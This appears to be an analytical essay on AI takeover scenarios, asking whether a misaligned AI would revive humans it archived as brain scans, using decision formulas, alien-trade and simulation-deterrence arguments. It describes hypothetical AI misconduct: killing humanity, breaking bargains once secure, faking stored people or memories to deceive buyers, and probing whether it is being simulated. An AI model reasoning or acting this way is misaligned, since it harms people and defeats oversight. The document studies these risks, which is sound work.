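# Why an AI might never revive archived humans once its position is secure

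## Storing people now and reviving them later: the choice an AI would face

In a hypothetical AI takeover, one or more artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all power from humanity. Most writing on the subject is about how many people would survive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die and that the chance of human extinction is about one in four. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

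An AI might preserve people's brains, or scan them and store the scans, and put off deciding whether to revive anyone. This would leave those people somewhere between survival and death. Whether they were ever revived would depend on the AI's goals at a later time, when nobody could force it to do anything.

Suppose a company trains a *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI whose goals go against what its makers intended, and the AI takes control, either by force or gradually. For some time afterwards its control is strong but incomplete, because living people could still sabotage its machinery or build a second AI to compete with it. It would be safer without them. But nobody can reconstruct a brain that has decayed, and the contents of human brains might turn out to be useful. So the AI kills people in the ordinary sense but keeps their brains, either as chemically fixed tissue in cold storage or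 as data, and postpones the decision about whether to revive them. A few thousand years later, the archive still exists and nothing threatens the AI any more. The AI may never revive the people in the archive, even if it never decides against doing so.

An *archived person* exists only as a brain scan or a preserved brain and has no ongoing experience. An *upload* is a brain copied into software. It is *running* when it has experiences and *paused* when it is only stored, so a paused upload is an archived person. *Revival* means bringing an archived person back to a continuing life, in a body or as a running upload. Someone living as a running upload has therefore already been revived, however strange that life is.

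The difference between storing people and reviving them affects how deaths are counted. Greenblatt treats an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, and as survival if the person consented or would come to accept it. He has working copies in mind ("digitizing and emulating someone's brain"), so an archived person doesn't yet count as either. She will have survived if the AI revives her on terms she would accept, even in ten thousand years, but not if it wipes the disk. Greenblatt also counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, and an AI could easily put off deciding what to do with an archive for longer than that.

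### Could anyone come back from storage?

The question assumes that scanning and revival are technically possible. Nobody has shown this for a mouse, let alone a person, and the closest work so far has been on a fly.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems published a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks, cleans its head, turns toward a smell and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separated what researchers had measured in real flies from what engineers had added. The measured part is a wiring map, finished in 2024, of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. The map shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses,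 but not how strong the signal is at each synapse or how the synapse changes with learning.

Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley had to add missing details to turn such a map into a working simulation. They used another program's predictions for the chemical type of each synapse and gave every neuron the same firing threshold, since nobody can measure each neuron's threshold. Their model traced a path from the taste of sugar to the unfolding of the fly's proboscis and predicted which cells should fire along the way. When experimenters switched those cells on in live flies, only some of the predictions held.

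So a wiring map captures much of an animal's behaviour, but not all of it. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the value of a human wiring map for emulation depends critically on closing this gap between structure and function.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much a preserved brain holds. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, asking them to imagine a perfect case of aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue with chemicals and then cools it. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain could in theory support a successful emulation. The median was 41% for whether such a brain would retain enough to decode at least some long-term memories, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so that median mostly reflects a split. I would be cautious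 about relying on the 40%, because only about 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied, and the paper's listed affiliations include the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer.

The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, while Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects one within the next few decades. Neither date matters much here, because in this scenario an AI with far more labour at its disposal would do the research. The AI also doesn't need to know how to revive people when it stores them, only to think that it might learn. The argument assumes that it does learn, because otherwise the archived people stay archived and the AI never faces a choice about reviving them.

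### Revive, keep or delete

Suppose that the AI reconsiders the archive from time to time. At each date it has three options, and it takes whichever has the highest value by its own goals:

- revive the people, worth B − R
- keep storing them, worth O − S
- delete the archive, worth 0

B is the benefit to the AI of having these people live again, whatever its source. R is the burden of revival: bodies or computers, upkeep, and any danger that living people pose to the AI. S is the burden of storage until the AI next considers the question. O is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open instead of settling it now. It includes everything the AI might later gain from the archive, including from a later revival. Much of O may come from the archive's value as a *hedge*, something the AI keeps because it would be useful if an uncertain possibility turned out to be true. Of the three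 choices, only deletion can't be undone by a later decision.

Preserved brains can be very cheap to store. *planning for preservation in the age of ai*, an essay that the brain-preservation company Nectome paid for, points out that tissue fixed by Nectome's method keeps indefinitely at temperatures that occur naturally on Earth, such as those of Arctic permafrost. Nectome sells the procedure, but cold tissue costs little to keep even if the procedure preserves it poorly. Scans are harder to store. Asimov Press cites a 2023 estimate that images of one mouse brain would take up about 500 petabytes, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons. An AI in a hurry would probably store tissue first and scan it when computing power was plentiful.

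Reviving people takes more resources than storing them, and how much more depends on the form in which they are revived. According to Greenblatt, preserving the Earth's environment takes the most resources, keeping people alive in bodies takes fewer, and keeping them only as uploads takes the fewest.

The Nectome essay compares an archive of people to a great-grandmother's notes, which a very rich heir would tuck away just in case rather than burn for fuel. This is a persuasive argument for storage, but it also shows how little storage implies about use, because a family can keep such notes for generations without reading them. In the essay, revival depends on "some strange purpose", and the main example is a sale to aliens, who might give the people good lives if they were benevolent.

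The formula gives the same result. While living people endanger the AI, R is so large that the AI won't revive anyone, and it keeps the archive rather than deleting it whenever O > S. It does not need any reason to revive people for their own sake. An AI that looks forward to having people around again and an AI that regards them as possible trade goods would make the same archive at the same time, so the archive alone would not show which of them had made it. It would be evidence of a wish to revive people only if storage took so many resources, or the archive were so weak a hedge, that no other kind of AI would keep one.

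### What security changes

An AI has a *secure position* when no human, rival AI or accident seriously threatens its control. Reaching that position changes both its reasons for reviving archived humans and its reasons against doing so.

R. Greenblatt notes that an AI without total dominance is at least slightly threatened by humans, and that it might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most of them. Once the AI is secure, living people are harmless to it, and the only remaining drawback of keeping them alive is the resources they need.

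Security also lowers O, because a hedge against disaster is worth little to an AI that no longer expects disasters. A reason for storing people has *lapsed* when circumstances change so that it no longer applies. The same event can therefore make revival safe for the AI and the archive pointless.

This example uses made-up numbers in arbitrary units to show how the two effects combine. Before the AI is secure, let B = 5, upkeep = 1, danger = 100, O = 10 and S = 0.1. Once it is secure, the danger is zero, so R falls from 101 to 1.

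| Situation | Revive | Keep storing | Delete | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before security, B = 5, O = 10 | 5 − 101 = −96 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 0 | Stores |
| After security, B = 5, hedges gone | 5 − 1 = 4 | at most 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 | 0 | Revives |
| After security, B = 0, O = 0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0 | Stores indefinitely |
| After security, B = 0, O = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 | Deletes |

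If B were 0 instead of 5 in the first row, revival would be worth −101, and the AI would still store people. The difference between the two AIs becomes visible only once their positions are secure.

In the second row, the archive no longer serves as a hedge, so it offers only the same revival at a later date. That is worth at most 4, minus storage in the meantime. The AI revives people, but the margin is only 0.1, which is small enough that the AI could keep postponing revival indefinitely.

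The third row describes the most worrying case. Each time the AI reviews the archive, it finds that storing people is slightly worth the resources but reviving them is not, and it can keep reaching the same result indefinitely. It can do this without bearing people a grudge or abandoning any resolution. To the people inside, this is no different from deletion, except that the AI could still decide to revive them.

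The example also gives some reason for hope, because to be worthwhile, revival had to be worth more than 101 to the AI before it was secure, but only more than 1 afterwards. In practice, revival may take only a tiny share of the AI's resources (Greenblatt suggests something like a trillionth of what it eventually has, for people who live as uploads). Scans also help, since an AI can run a copy and keep the original record, so revival need not use up the archive. Even a small lasting benefit might then be enough, but if B is zero, the AI has no reason to revive anyone, however few resources it would take.

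### Bargains, plans and undertakings

Saying that an AI which stores people "for later" has promised to revive them could describe any of several arrangements, which fail in different ways.

In a *bargain with people*, the AI offers revival, before or while taking power, in return for something it needs, such as help or an end to resistance. People do their part first, and the AI does its part last. This creates a *commitment problem*, in which a party would gain by binding itself to a later act but will have no reason to perform it when the time comes. The AI benefits if people believe the offer, because they will then cooperate. Once it is secure and no longer needs their cooperation, reviving them would use resources and bring it nothing in return. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases in which AIs gain power by trading with humans and then largely keep to the deals. In a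 takeover by his definition, then, people have either made no such deals or cannot count on the AI to honour them.

If an AI makes a plan on its own to revive people, it can later drop that plan without breaking an agreement, even if it fully intended to revive them when things were calmer and recorded that intention in its files. Sensible agents revise their plans when their reasons change, so the plan is only as durable as the reasons for it. Outsiders can easily mistake such a plan for a bargain, because "we will bring you back later" reads the same whether or not anybody gave something in return.

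An *undertaking to a third party* is an agreement between the AI and some other power, perhaps another civilization or another AI, about what will happen to the archive. The archived people take no part in it and are closer to cargo. Such an agreement can survive the AI's victory over humanity because the other power, unlike the archived people, may be able to inspect the archive, pay on delivery or refuse further trade. But it may require only that the AI keep the records intact and hand them over.

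Archived people cannot sue, strike or withhold anything, so a secure AI would revive them only if its own goals or its dealings with others still gave it a reason to after the danger had passed. For each reason an AI might have to store people, the question is whether that reason would still apply once the AI was secure.

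## People stored as a backup or as a source of information

In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Alexey Turchin tries to persuade a misaligned AI that destroying people would be against its own interests. He published the text for AI systems to read, and it combines around 40 arguments, most of which rest on small chances of very large losses. He estimates a chance of about 1% that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer. According to proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), Turchin is a Russian transhumanist who collects as much data about himself as he can in pursuit of digital immortality. In the message, he asks the AI to resurrect him from that data.

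He mostly argues for keeping people alive. But if an AI has to kill humanity, he recommends that it freeze people's brains, or at least scan them and keep the data almost forever. He writes that an AI could store such data for billions of years and revive people if it needed them for some goal.

### Why killing people becomes less useful

Turchin calls an AI "young" when it has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous kind because people may try to stop it and it faces competitors. A young AI also depends on people. If it killed everyone, the power stations would stop, and so would its computers. He therefore doubts there is any real period in which an AI can do without people but still has to fear them.

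In a later forum discussion of why an AI might save people, he described how the usefulness of killing them falls as the AI grows:

- During the takeover, it may be very high.
- While the AI builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around the Sun that captures its energy), it is high, because the AI wants the Earth's atoms.
- Once the sphere exists, it is about a trillionth, which is the cost of leaving a hole in the sphere.
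- For an AI the size of a galaxy, it is something like 10⁻³⁵.

In his message, Turchin reaches a similarly tiny figure by estimating the weight of a space station. At 10 tons of material per person, a station for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons, less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system. He says data about people would need only several milligrams of storage, enough for exabytes. That looks too low for brain scans, since the mouse figure from Asimov Press implies more than 500 exabytes of images for one human brain. But even at 500 exabytes per person and a milligram per exabyte, scans of 8 billion people would weigh about 4,000 tons, far less than the station.

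He also estimated, in the forum discussion, that preserving people removes about a 2% risk to the AI's survival, as the AI would see it. He gives the AI at least a 10% chance of being in a simulation and about a 10% chance of meeting aliens. In each case he assumes a one-in-ten chance that having preserved people makes a difference, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. These inputs are guesses, but preserving people would use only a hundred-billionth of the AI's matter, so he could be wrong by a factor of a million and people would still be worth keeping.

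A critic in that discussion objected that a larger AI can do more with each ton, so the absolute amount of resources used to keep people matters, not the share. This is a fair point about an AI that simply wants more of something, because a ton of steel makes at least as many paperclips for a huge AI as for a small one. But a bigger AI also has more to lose if it is destroyed, so comparing shares is reasonable as long as the 2% holds.

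The critic's other, more damaging objection is that an AI could wipe people out, keep their genomes and brain maps in cold storage, and lose very little. The reply was that scanning brains would take a lot of resources for a very young AI, so it might keep people alive until a later stage, when their atoms would be worth almost nothing to it. But the critic answered that preserving brains with cold or chemicals should take very few resources compared with housing people in space, and the low cost of storing fixed tissue supports this. Turchin seems to have noticed the problem himself, since he suggested announcing that an AI which merely freezes everyone would fail any simulated test of friendliness.

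His stages also help living people more than archived ones. The AI has little reason to kill a living person whose atoms are nearly worthless to it, and she survives if it does nothing. An archived person is revived only if the AI acts, however small a share of its resources that would take.

### People as a backup

An AI might keep people in case something breaks that only people could repair. People have already built AI from scratch once, and no artificial backup has done that. *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI that keeps a small population of human caretakers for emergencies. The essay calls them "biological insurance".

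The storage cost S works like an insurance premium. It is worth paying if

p × L > S

where p is the chance of a failure that only people could repair, and L is the loss they would prevent. An AI can lower p by building spare copies of itself. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that each installation has a 10% chance of failing in a given century, that the failures are independent, and that people are needed only if every installation fails. Let L be 10,000 and let storage cost 0.1 per century.

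| Installations | Chance that all fail in a century | Value of the backup (p × L) | Worth storing people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | No |

With six installations, the archive costs ten times as much as it is worth.

In practice, failures are often not independent. Every copy might have the same design flaw, and people would then be useful because they are so unlike the AI. If a shared flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling everything in a century, p cannot fall below 1 in 10,000 however many copies the AI makes, and in this example the archive stays worth keeping.

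The AI could make its backups less alike, for instance by keeping old versions of itself or machines built to a different design. A commenter on *Living with AGI* suggests that sealed, highly redundant machines might be more robust than people, who are unpredictable and may become politically unstable over long periods. People would then matter only if a fault defeated every artificial design but humans could still fix it.

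It is hard to say how many such faults there are. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human involvement would help with almost none of the problems a superintelligence faces. One of its examples is chess, where a human and an AI together play worse than the AI alone. This is only weak evidence about backups, because the AI in the example is working properly, while a backup would be used when the AI is faulty.

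Another drawback of archived people is that something has to revive them. An AI that has failed completely can't, and an automatic system capable of running uploads or growing bodies could probably restart the AI instead. An archive is therefore useful mainly when the AI is damaged but can still operate the revival equipment.

To recover from a total failure, the AI would need people who were already awake, so it might revive a few engineers and keep them on standby. This is the only way the backup motive could give people continuing lives while the AI was secure, and it would require only those few. The AI would also have to decide how much freedom to allow them. The commenter on *Living with AGI* notes that people with too much freedom might rebel, while people under total control might lose the ability to improvise that made them worth keeping.

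Everyone else would stay in storage until something went wrong, just as homeowners claim on fire insurance only after a fire. Any small risk that remains once the AI is secure may justify storing people, but it gives the AI no reason to revive them before an emergency. Anyone revived in an emergency might not be kept alive after finishing the repairs, since the AI would then be secure again.

### People as a source of information

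Turchin also argues that a future AI will need to simulate the human past. It could use the simulations to estimate how likely its own development was, and from that work out what kinds of alien AI it might meet. It could also try to resolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Destroying people early on would make this research harder, because each person holds unique information that might be almost impossible to reconstruct.

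The AI's reason to store people as a source of information about aliens would last longer than its reason to store them as a backup. Aliens might still exist after the AI had secured the Earth, and it would have far more computing power to study that possibility. This reason would end when the AI had learned what it could from human records, or when further study was no longer worth the effort. Meeting real aliens would also make human history less important as evidence about them.

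The AI might not need to run anyone to get this information. If it could decode the structure of a preserved brain, it could read what the person had known or believed. Neuroscientists are split on whether preserved structure holds enough information to decode even some memories. If it does, an archive could be useful to the AI for a very long time without anyone in it experiencing anything.

*AI Needs Us?*, a forum essay, gives a reason to think that reading would not be enough. It draws on Stephen Wolfram's work on *computationally irreducible* systems, whose behaviour can only be found out by going through every step. If people are like this, an AI that wanted to know how someone would react to a famine, or to a message from aliens, would have to run that person as an upload and watch.

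But an experimenter would not need to give her a continuing life. To compare reactions, the AI would start each copy from the same stored state, change one condition, run the copy for as long as the test required and then reset it. Letting the copies live on would use more resources and teach the AI little more about the question. The same woman might experience one afternoon a thousand times, each time with no memory of the others. Some of those afternoons could be terrible, because an accurate simulation of history has to include wars and plagues. Her original record would remain in the archive, and no copy would carry on with her life.

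If the AI wanted to know how civilizations develop over thousands of years, it might simulate a whole population, and people in it could live for decades. An archived person who lived on in such a world would count as revived, at least until the experiment ended. But the AI would have little reason to use archived people in particular. To learn about aliens, it would want to vary the starting conditions, and it could create new inhabitants to suit them.

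The AI also would not need to study everyone. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many subjects makes the result only ten times as precise. *AI Needs Us?* also accepts that an AI could predict some human behaviour without tracing every event. A theory of what aliens are like would probably depend more on general patterns than on exactly what one person would do.

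### The argument from irreversibility

Turchin's best reply is that an AI cannot yet know what uses it will find for people. Killing them is irreversible, and he advises the AI to postpone all irreversible acts until it has either finished improving itself or explored the universe and built a complete model of it. He also argues that killing people by mistake is worse than sparing them by mistake, because an AI that spares them can still kill them later and keeps every option that involves having them around.

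Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) make the same case in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI. They argue that an AI planning to turn planets into computers should keep its options open, because it should expect to learn much more than it knows now. If it is determined to kill people anyway, they ask it to make sure it could bring them back if their existence later helped its goals.

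One commenter answered *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* in the role of the AI. This AI would probably keep people in some form until it knew they were not useful, but it expected to settle on an optimal strategy eventually and warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a forum post that defends the argument from irreversibility, also claims only a "conditional and temporary reprieve" for humanity. It adds that an AI that considers only what its actions cause would have no reason for restraint once people stopped being useful.

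An AI might keep archived people much longer than it would spare living ones. Storing the records takes so few resources that even a tiny chance of finding a use for them might justify it.

But the argument gives the AI no reason to revive anyone, because leaving people in storage is itself reversible. If preserved tissue were decaying, waiting would destroy information, but a cautious AI could prevent that by scanning the tissue and copying the scans.

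Caution might even give the AI a slight reason not to revive people. Revived people would form new memories and relationships, which the AI would destroy if it later changed its mind and ended their lives without storing them again. Waiting deprives archived people of years they could have spent alive, but the AI would count this as a loss only if it already cared about their lives for some other reason.

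## People stored for sale to aliens

An AI might store people to sell them. Nate Soares describes an AI that wants only paperclips, a standard example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. It kills humanity to get more paperclips, but it might first scan human brains and save the scans in case it later meets an advanced alien civilization that would trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might accept the trade and give the people a small part of their own territory to live in. Soares thinks humans might make the same kind of trade if they had built a friendly AI and then met an AI that had wiped out its makers.

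He brings this up while arguing against the idea that a misaligned AI would spare people out of a general spirit of cooperation. The paperclip AI has no such spirit and stores people because aliens will pay for them. Humanity gives it nothing in exchange and agrees to nothing. Anyone who lives again does so because some aliens happen to feel compassion for a species that got itself killed.

The aliens would therefore be the ones to revive people, and the outcome would depend on their competence as well as their compassion. Soares points out that the aliens may very well not be nice. In a related discussion, he also worried that kind aliens might misunderstand people and give every human freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many would not survive.

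Soares accepts that a sale could happen, but he doesn't think every warning about AI has to mention it. He compares this to advising people to wear a seatbelt without adding that death might turn out to be impossible. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, his book with Yudkowsky, is just as dismissive of survival scenarios in general. It says AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone, and compares hoping for such scenarios to drinking poison because a brilliant doctor might save you but leave you paralysed from the neck down. The page offers no figures and doesn't discuss sales, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to people an AI had already stored.

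### What a sale requires

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) lists the conditions for selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. The seller must have a cookie, and Arnault must value it at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky uses the example to explain why people could not pay an AI to leave Earth its sunlight, but the same conditions apply to an AI selling stored people to aliens.

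The AI would own the only genuine records of humanity, but it could still face competition because aliens might not need genuine humans. If they were curious about how creatures like us behave, they could design some. If they wanted to help a ruined species, they might find one nearer to them. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter suggested that an easily made fake could satisfy a preference about living humans, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

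The AI could also cheat by selling invented people, because aliens who had never met a human would find it hard to check whether a scan came from a real one. But this would save very little, since real records take so few resources to keep.

A sale also makes most sense when the two sides are fairly evenly matched, so that neither can easily rob the other. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that theft can be more profitable than trade, as when Europeans could gain more from Native Americans' land than from trading with them. An AI that met much weaker aliens could take what they had and keep the archive. Much stronger aliens could take the archive without paying, though they might still revive the people in it if they were kind.

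### Why the AI would leave the records unrun

When the AI decides what to do with people, it probably won't know which aliens exist or what they would pay for. A commenter in the 2025 discussion argued that storing people as uploads is the safest choice because the AI could trade them "to the widest variety of beings". If a buyer wanted people living in their old solar system, the AI could rebuild it after agreeing on a price. The AI would lose only buyers who insisted on the original solar system, running without interruption, which the commenter thought was a very specific thing to care about.

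More kinds of buyer could also raise the price. If the AI had only living people in an intact solar system to sell, it could sell only to a narrow group of altruists. With stored records, it could also take bids from buyers the commenter called "Weird Curious Zookeepers", and the altruists would have to outbid them.

Some buyers might pay extra for people the AI had never revived. If the AI revived people and left them in poor conditions for millions of years, their society might change a great deal. The commenter suggested that aliens who cared about humanity could see the result as stunted and prefer a copy from before the revival.

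This is a reason to keep an untouched original of each record, but only a weak reason never to run a copy. A paperclip AI doesn't need a strong reason, because running people would use resources that could become paperclips and wouldn't bring a buyer any sooner. In the earlier formula, a possible sale adds to O, the option value of the archive, but not to B, the benefit of having people live again now.

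The AI might revive a few people to prove that the stored copies work, since a careful buyer could ask to see some running before paying for billions. But the AI could wait until a buyer arrived, run those few only during the inspection, and then pause them again.

Another commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* worried that an AI might keep uploads paused until it met an alien AI that valued biological minds, which would probably never happen. Greenblatt agreed that uploads who stay paused forever count as dead. He added that running some of them takes so few resources on a cosmic scale that he would expect it to happen if there were "literally any motive" for it. He may be right, but an AI that stored people only to sell them wouldn't have that motive, because it would be waiting for somebody else to want them alive.

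### What the buyers might want

The longest exchange under the post was about whether buyers would treat people well. The commenter who had argued for stored uploads gave less than a 50% chance, and "really" less than 10%, that trade would lead to people straightforwardly surviving. Some buyers might pay for a fully preserved humanity with its own star system. Others might be intellectually interested in humans and want a pristine copy, which they could study without giving anyone a life. Others might wish people well and build them "a pretty nice zoo" that also served the buyers' other purposes.

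Greenblatt said he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people would consider about as bad as death. He expected much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to satisfy those humans' preferences. He also asked about buyers who would pay the AI not to do such things.

The commenter replied that aliens could care about too many different things for their wishes to match ours exactly. Aliens might respect our agency about as much as we respect a tree's, which is less than we respect a dog's. Someone who wishes a tree well still has to guess what would be good for it, and the commenter expected that far more advanced minds would similarly have to guess what would be good for us.

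Both could be right, because the AI can sell the same record more than once. Suppose a compassionate civilization and a zookeeper both want the same schoolteacher. The AI sells each of them a copy, and she lives well in one place and as an exhibit in the other. A buyer could prevent this only by paying for exclusive rights and being able to check that the AI respected them. Soares has asked whether the ordinary idea of death still applies if aliens buy several copies of a person, distort the person's mind before restoring it, or run it for the first time billions of years from now in a zoo.

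The kind of buyer also affects how many people are revived. A compassionate buyer might revive the whole archive, while a zoo might need only a few hundred people and leave the rest in storage.

Some buyers could treat people much worse than a zookeeper would. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions that somebody might pay an AI to harm people as part of a threat, which could lead to outcomes worse than death. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, since it's unclear why anyone would bother with such a powerless group. But an AI that cared only about the price would have no reason to refuse such a buyer. One commenter bet that many people, including religious people who hope their souls will live on, would fear even life in an alien zoo more than death.

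Greenblatt put a figure of about 75% on trade giving AIs enough incentive to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He attached two conditions:

- The AIs care about *acausal trade*, meaning trade between parties who never make contact and only reason about what the other would do.
- Nobody else pays even more for a different outcome.

The second condition sets aside most of what Greenblatt and the commenter disagreed about, since the 75% no longer applies if zookeepers or collectors outbid the altruists. The figure also covers trade both with and without contact, so we can't infer from it how likely a sale to visiting aliens is. It is also about keeping people alive, which may not require reviving them. Greenblatt thinks AIs could plausibly trade with distant parties before they would otherwise have killed anyone, though he says this gets messier if the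 best way to take over involves killing people.

Soares was sceptical of what he took to be an estimate of more than 50% that AIs would sell backups of people to aliens, because the outcome seemed to him specific and narrow. Neither he nor Greenblatt had any data about aliens, so the nearest evidence is how humans would behave in the aliens' place. Greenblatt said he would lower his estimate for trade if he came to think that humans, on reflection, would not care at all about bailing out other humans.

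### Waiting for a buyer

Even if every buyer were kind, the archived people would have to wait for one to turn up. As an illustration, let k be the chance of meeting a buyer in any given year, P the price the buyer would pay, and s the yearly cost of storage. On average the AI waits 1/k years, so it spends s/k on storage before a sale. The archive is worth keeping if P is greater than s/k, or in other words if

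kP > s

An impatient AI gets the same result, because discounting the future shrinks the expected payment and the expected storage costs in the same proportion.

The chance that the AI meets at least one buyer before contact becomes impossible, after T years, is

1 − exp(−kT)

If every buyer revives the people it buys, their chance of revival equals the chance that the AI finds a buyer. That chance depends only on how common buyers are and how long the AI can keep looking. Price and storage costs determine whether the AI keeps the archive.

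To put made-up numbers on this, take the earlier estimate that scans of 8 billion people would weigh about 4,000 tons. Suppose the AI has to replace 4 kilograms of that material each year, a millionth of the total, and has ten billion years to meet a buyer. The buyer pays in raw matter, which the AI can turn into paperclips.

| Chance of meeting a buyer in a year (k) | Price above which storage is worthwhile | Chance of a sale in ten billion years |
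|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 4 million tons | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 40 million tons | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 400 million tons | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 4 billion tons | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 40 billion tons | 0.1% |

Four billion tons is roughly the weight of a rocky asteroid 1.5 kilometres across. A civilization that controlled one solar system could easily spare that much material, so an AI with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sale each year might sensibly keep the archive. But there would be a 99% chance that no buyer ever came, and the people would then stay in storage until the AI gave up on selling them.

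If only one buyer in four would give people lives worth having, their chance of such a life falls from 1% to about 0.25%.

The yearly chance would change over time. It might be close to zero while the AI was confined to one solar system and much higher once its expanding territory reached someone else's. In that case, kT stands for the sum of all the yearly chances. The AI could improve its odds by sending a copy of the archive with every probe, which would require more storage but save a long trip home when a buyer appeared.

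### When the hope of a sale runs out

An AI can still hope to sell archived people to aliens after it has defeated humanity, just as it can still want to learn about aliens. This reason to keep the archive ends when the AI has no more aliens to meet, either because it has explored everything within reach or because the expansion of the universe has carried any others too far away. If the archive has no other use by then, the AI deletes it.

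The AI might give up much earlier than that. Suppose it starts out thinking there's a 50% chance that buyers exist and, if they do, a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting one each year. After five billion years without a buyer, it should lower that 50% to about 0.7%. The expected income from the archive has then fallen by a factor of about 75, even though the records and the price a buyer would pay haven't changed. An AI that needs few resources to keep the records may still keep them, but the longer it goes without finding a buyer, the more likely it is to stop.

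A known buyer would greatly improve the odds. If the AI detected a civilization a thousand light years away that paid for the survivors of other species, it could expect a sale within thousands of years instead of billions, and so would have good reason to look after the records and make sure they worked. It still wouldn't need to revive anyone itself, because the buyer could do that after delivery.

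Buyers who paid only for people kept alive would change the AI's behaviour more. The AI would then benefit from running people whenever the yearly chance of meeting such a buyer, multiplied by the price, exceeded the extra yearly cost of running them. If running people cost a thousand times as much as storing them, and these buyers turned up once in a trillion years, the price would have to exceed about 4 trillion tons. A large civilization could still afford that, which is the mass of an asteroid some 15 kilometres across. The commenter who had argued for stored uploads thought that buyers willing to pay extra for living people would probably also care about their standard of living, so the AI might have to give them decent lives.

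The same commenter thought it very unlikely that the incentives would happen to favour exactly this outcome. Such buyers would also need a way to tell how people had spent the time before the sale. Otherwise the AI could leave everyone paused until a ship appeared, then run them with false memories of a long and happy history.

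## People stored in case the AI is in a simulation

An AI might also store people because it suspects that it is running inside a simulation. Whoever built the simulation could be watching how the AI treats people, and could reward it or switch it off. Unlike alien buyers, who might never arrive, the simulators would already be there if they exist. As long as the AI couldn't rule this out, it would have a reason to treat people well, or at least to keep them.

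### From Rolf Nelson to David Matolcsi

Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could protect themselves by using an AI's suspicion that it might be in a simulation. He developed the idea on a mailing list and on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In one version, Alice and Bob each want to build an AI. Alice's would be friendly and Bob's would be dangerous by mistake, but nobody knows which is which, so they toss a coin to decide who builds. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will build a copy of Bob's AI, give it exactly the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and shut it off unless it treats people decently.

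Bob's AI then can't tell whether Bob really won. Nelson assigned a value of 1 to taking over completely and 0.999 to taking over but leaving people reasonable autonomy. If p is the probability that Alice won, taking over completely is worth 1 − p on average, so the AI should leave people reasonable autonomy whenever p is above 0.001.

The philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument about humans in 2004. In his example, a villain named Dr. Evil has to decide whether to give in to a threat against a copy of himself when he might be the copy. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson doubted that Elga himself would give in if he were in Dr. Evil's place.

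Nelson had drawn on Nick Bostrom's argument that we might be living in a simulation. Bostrom later discussed Nelson's idea briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it *anthropic capture*, meaning that an AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation gives its possible simulators influence over what it does. Turchin included "Rolf Nelson's attack" in his message to future AIs. He added that most simulations would probably be inside other simulations, so an AI would be unsure how many levels there were.

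In September 2024, David Matolcsi published a much more detailed proposal, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He was replying to Soares, who had argued that no clever reasoning about simulations would make a superintelligence give people what they want.

### What Matolcsi offers

The proposal has four steps:

1. Humanity, or a civilization like it, builds an AI that shares its goals and then spreads across a large part of the universe.
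2. It uses a small share of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. These simulations only have to fool a young AI, one just clever enough to take over a planet. If computers couldn't manage that, the civilization could use real planets under a false sky.
3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch it. They want it to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
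4. If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has changed its code, they stop it. The most it can then expect is a server to run on.

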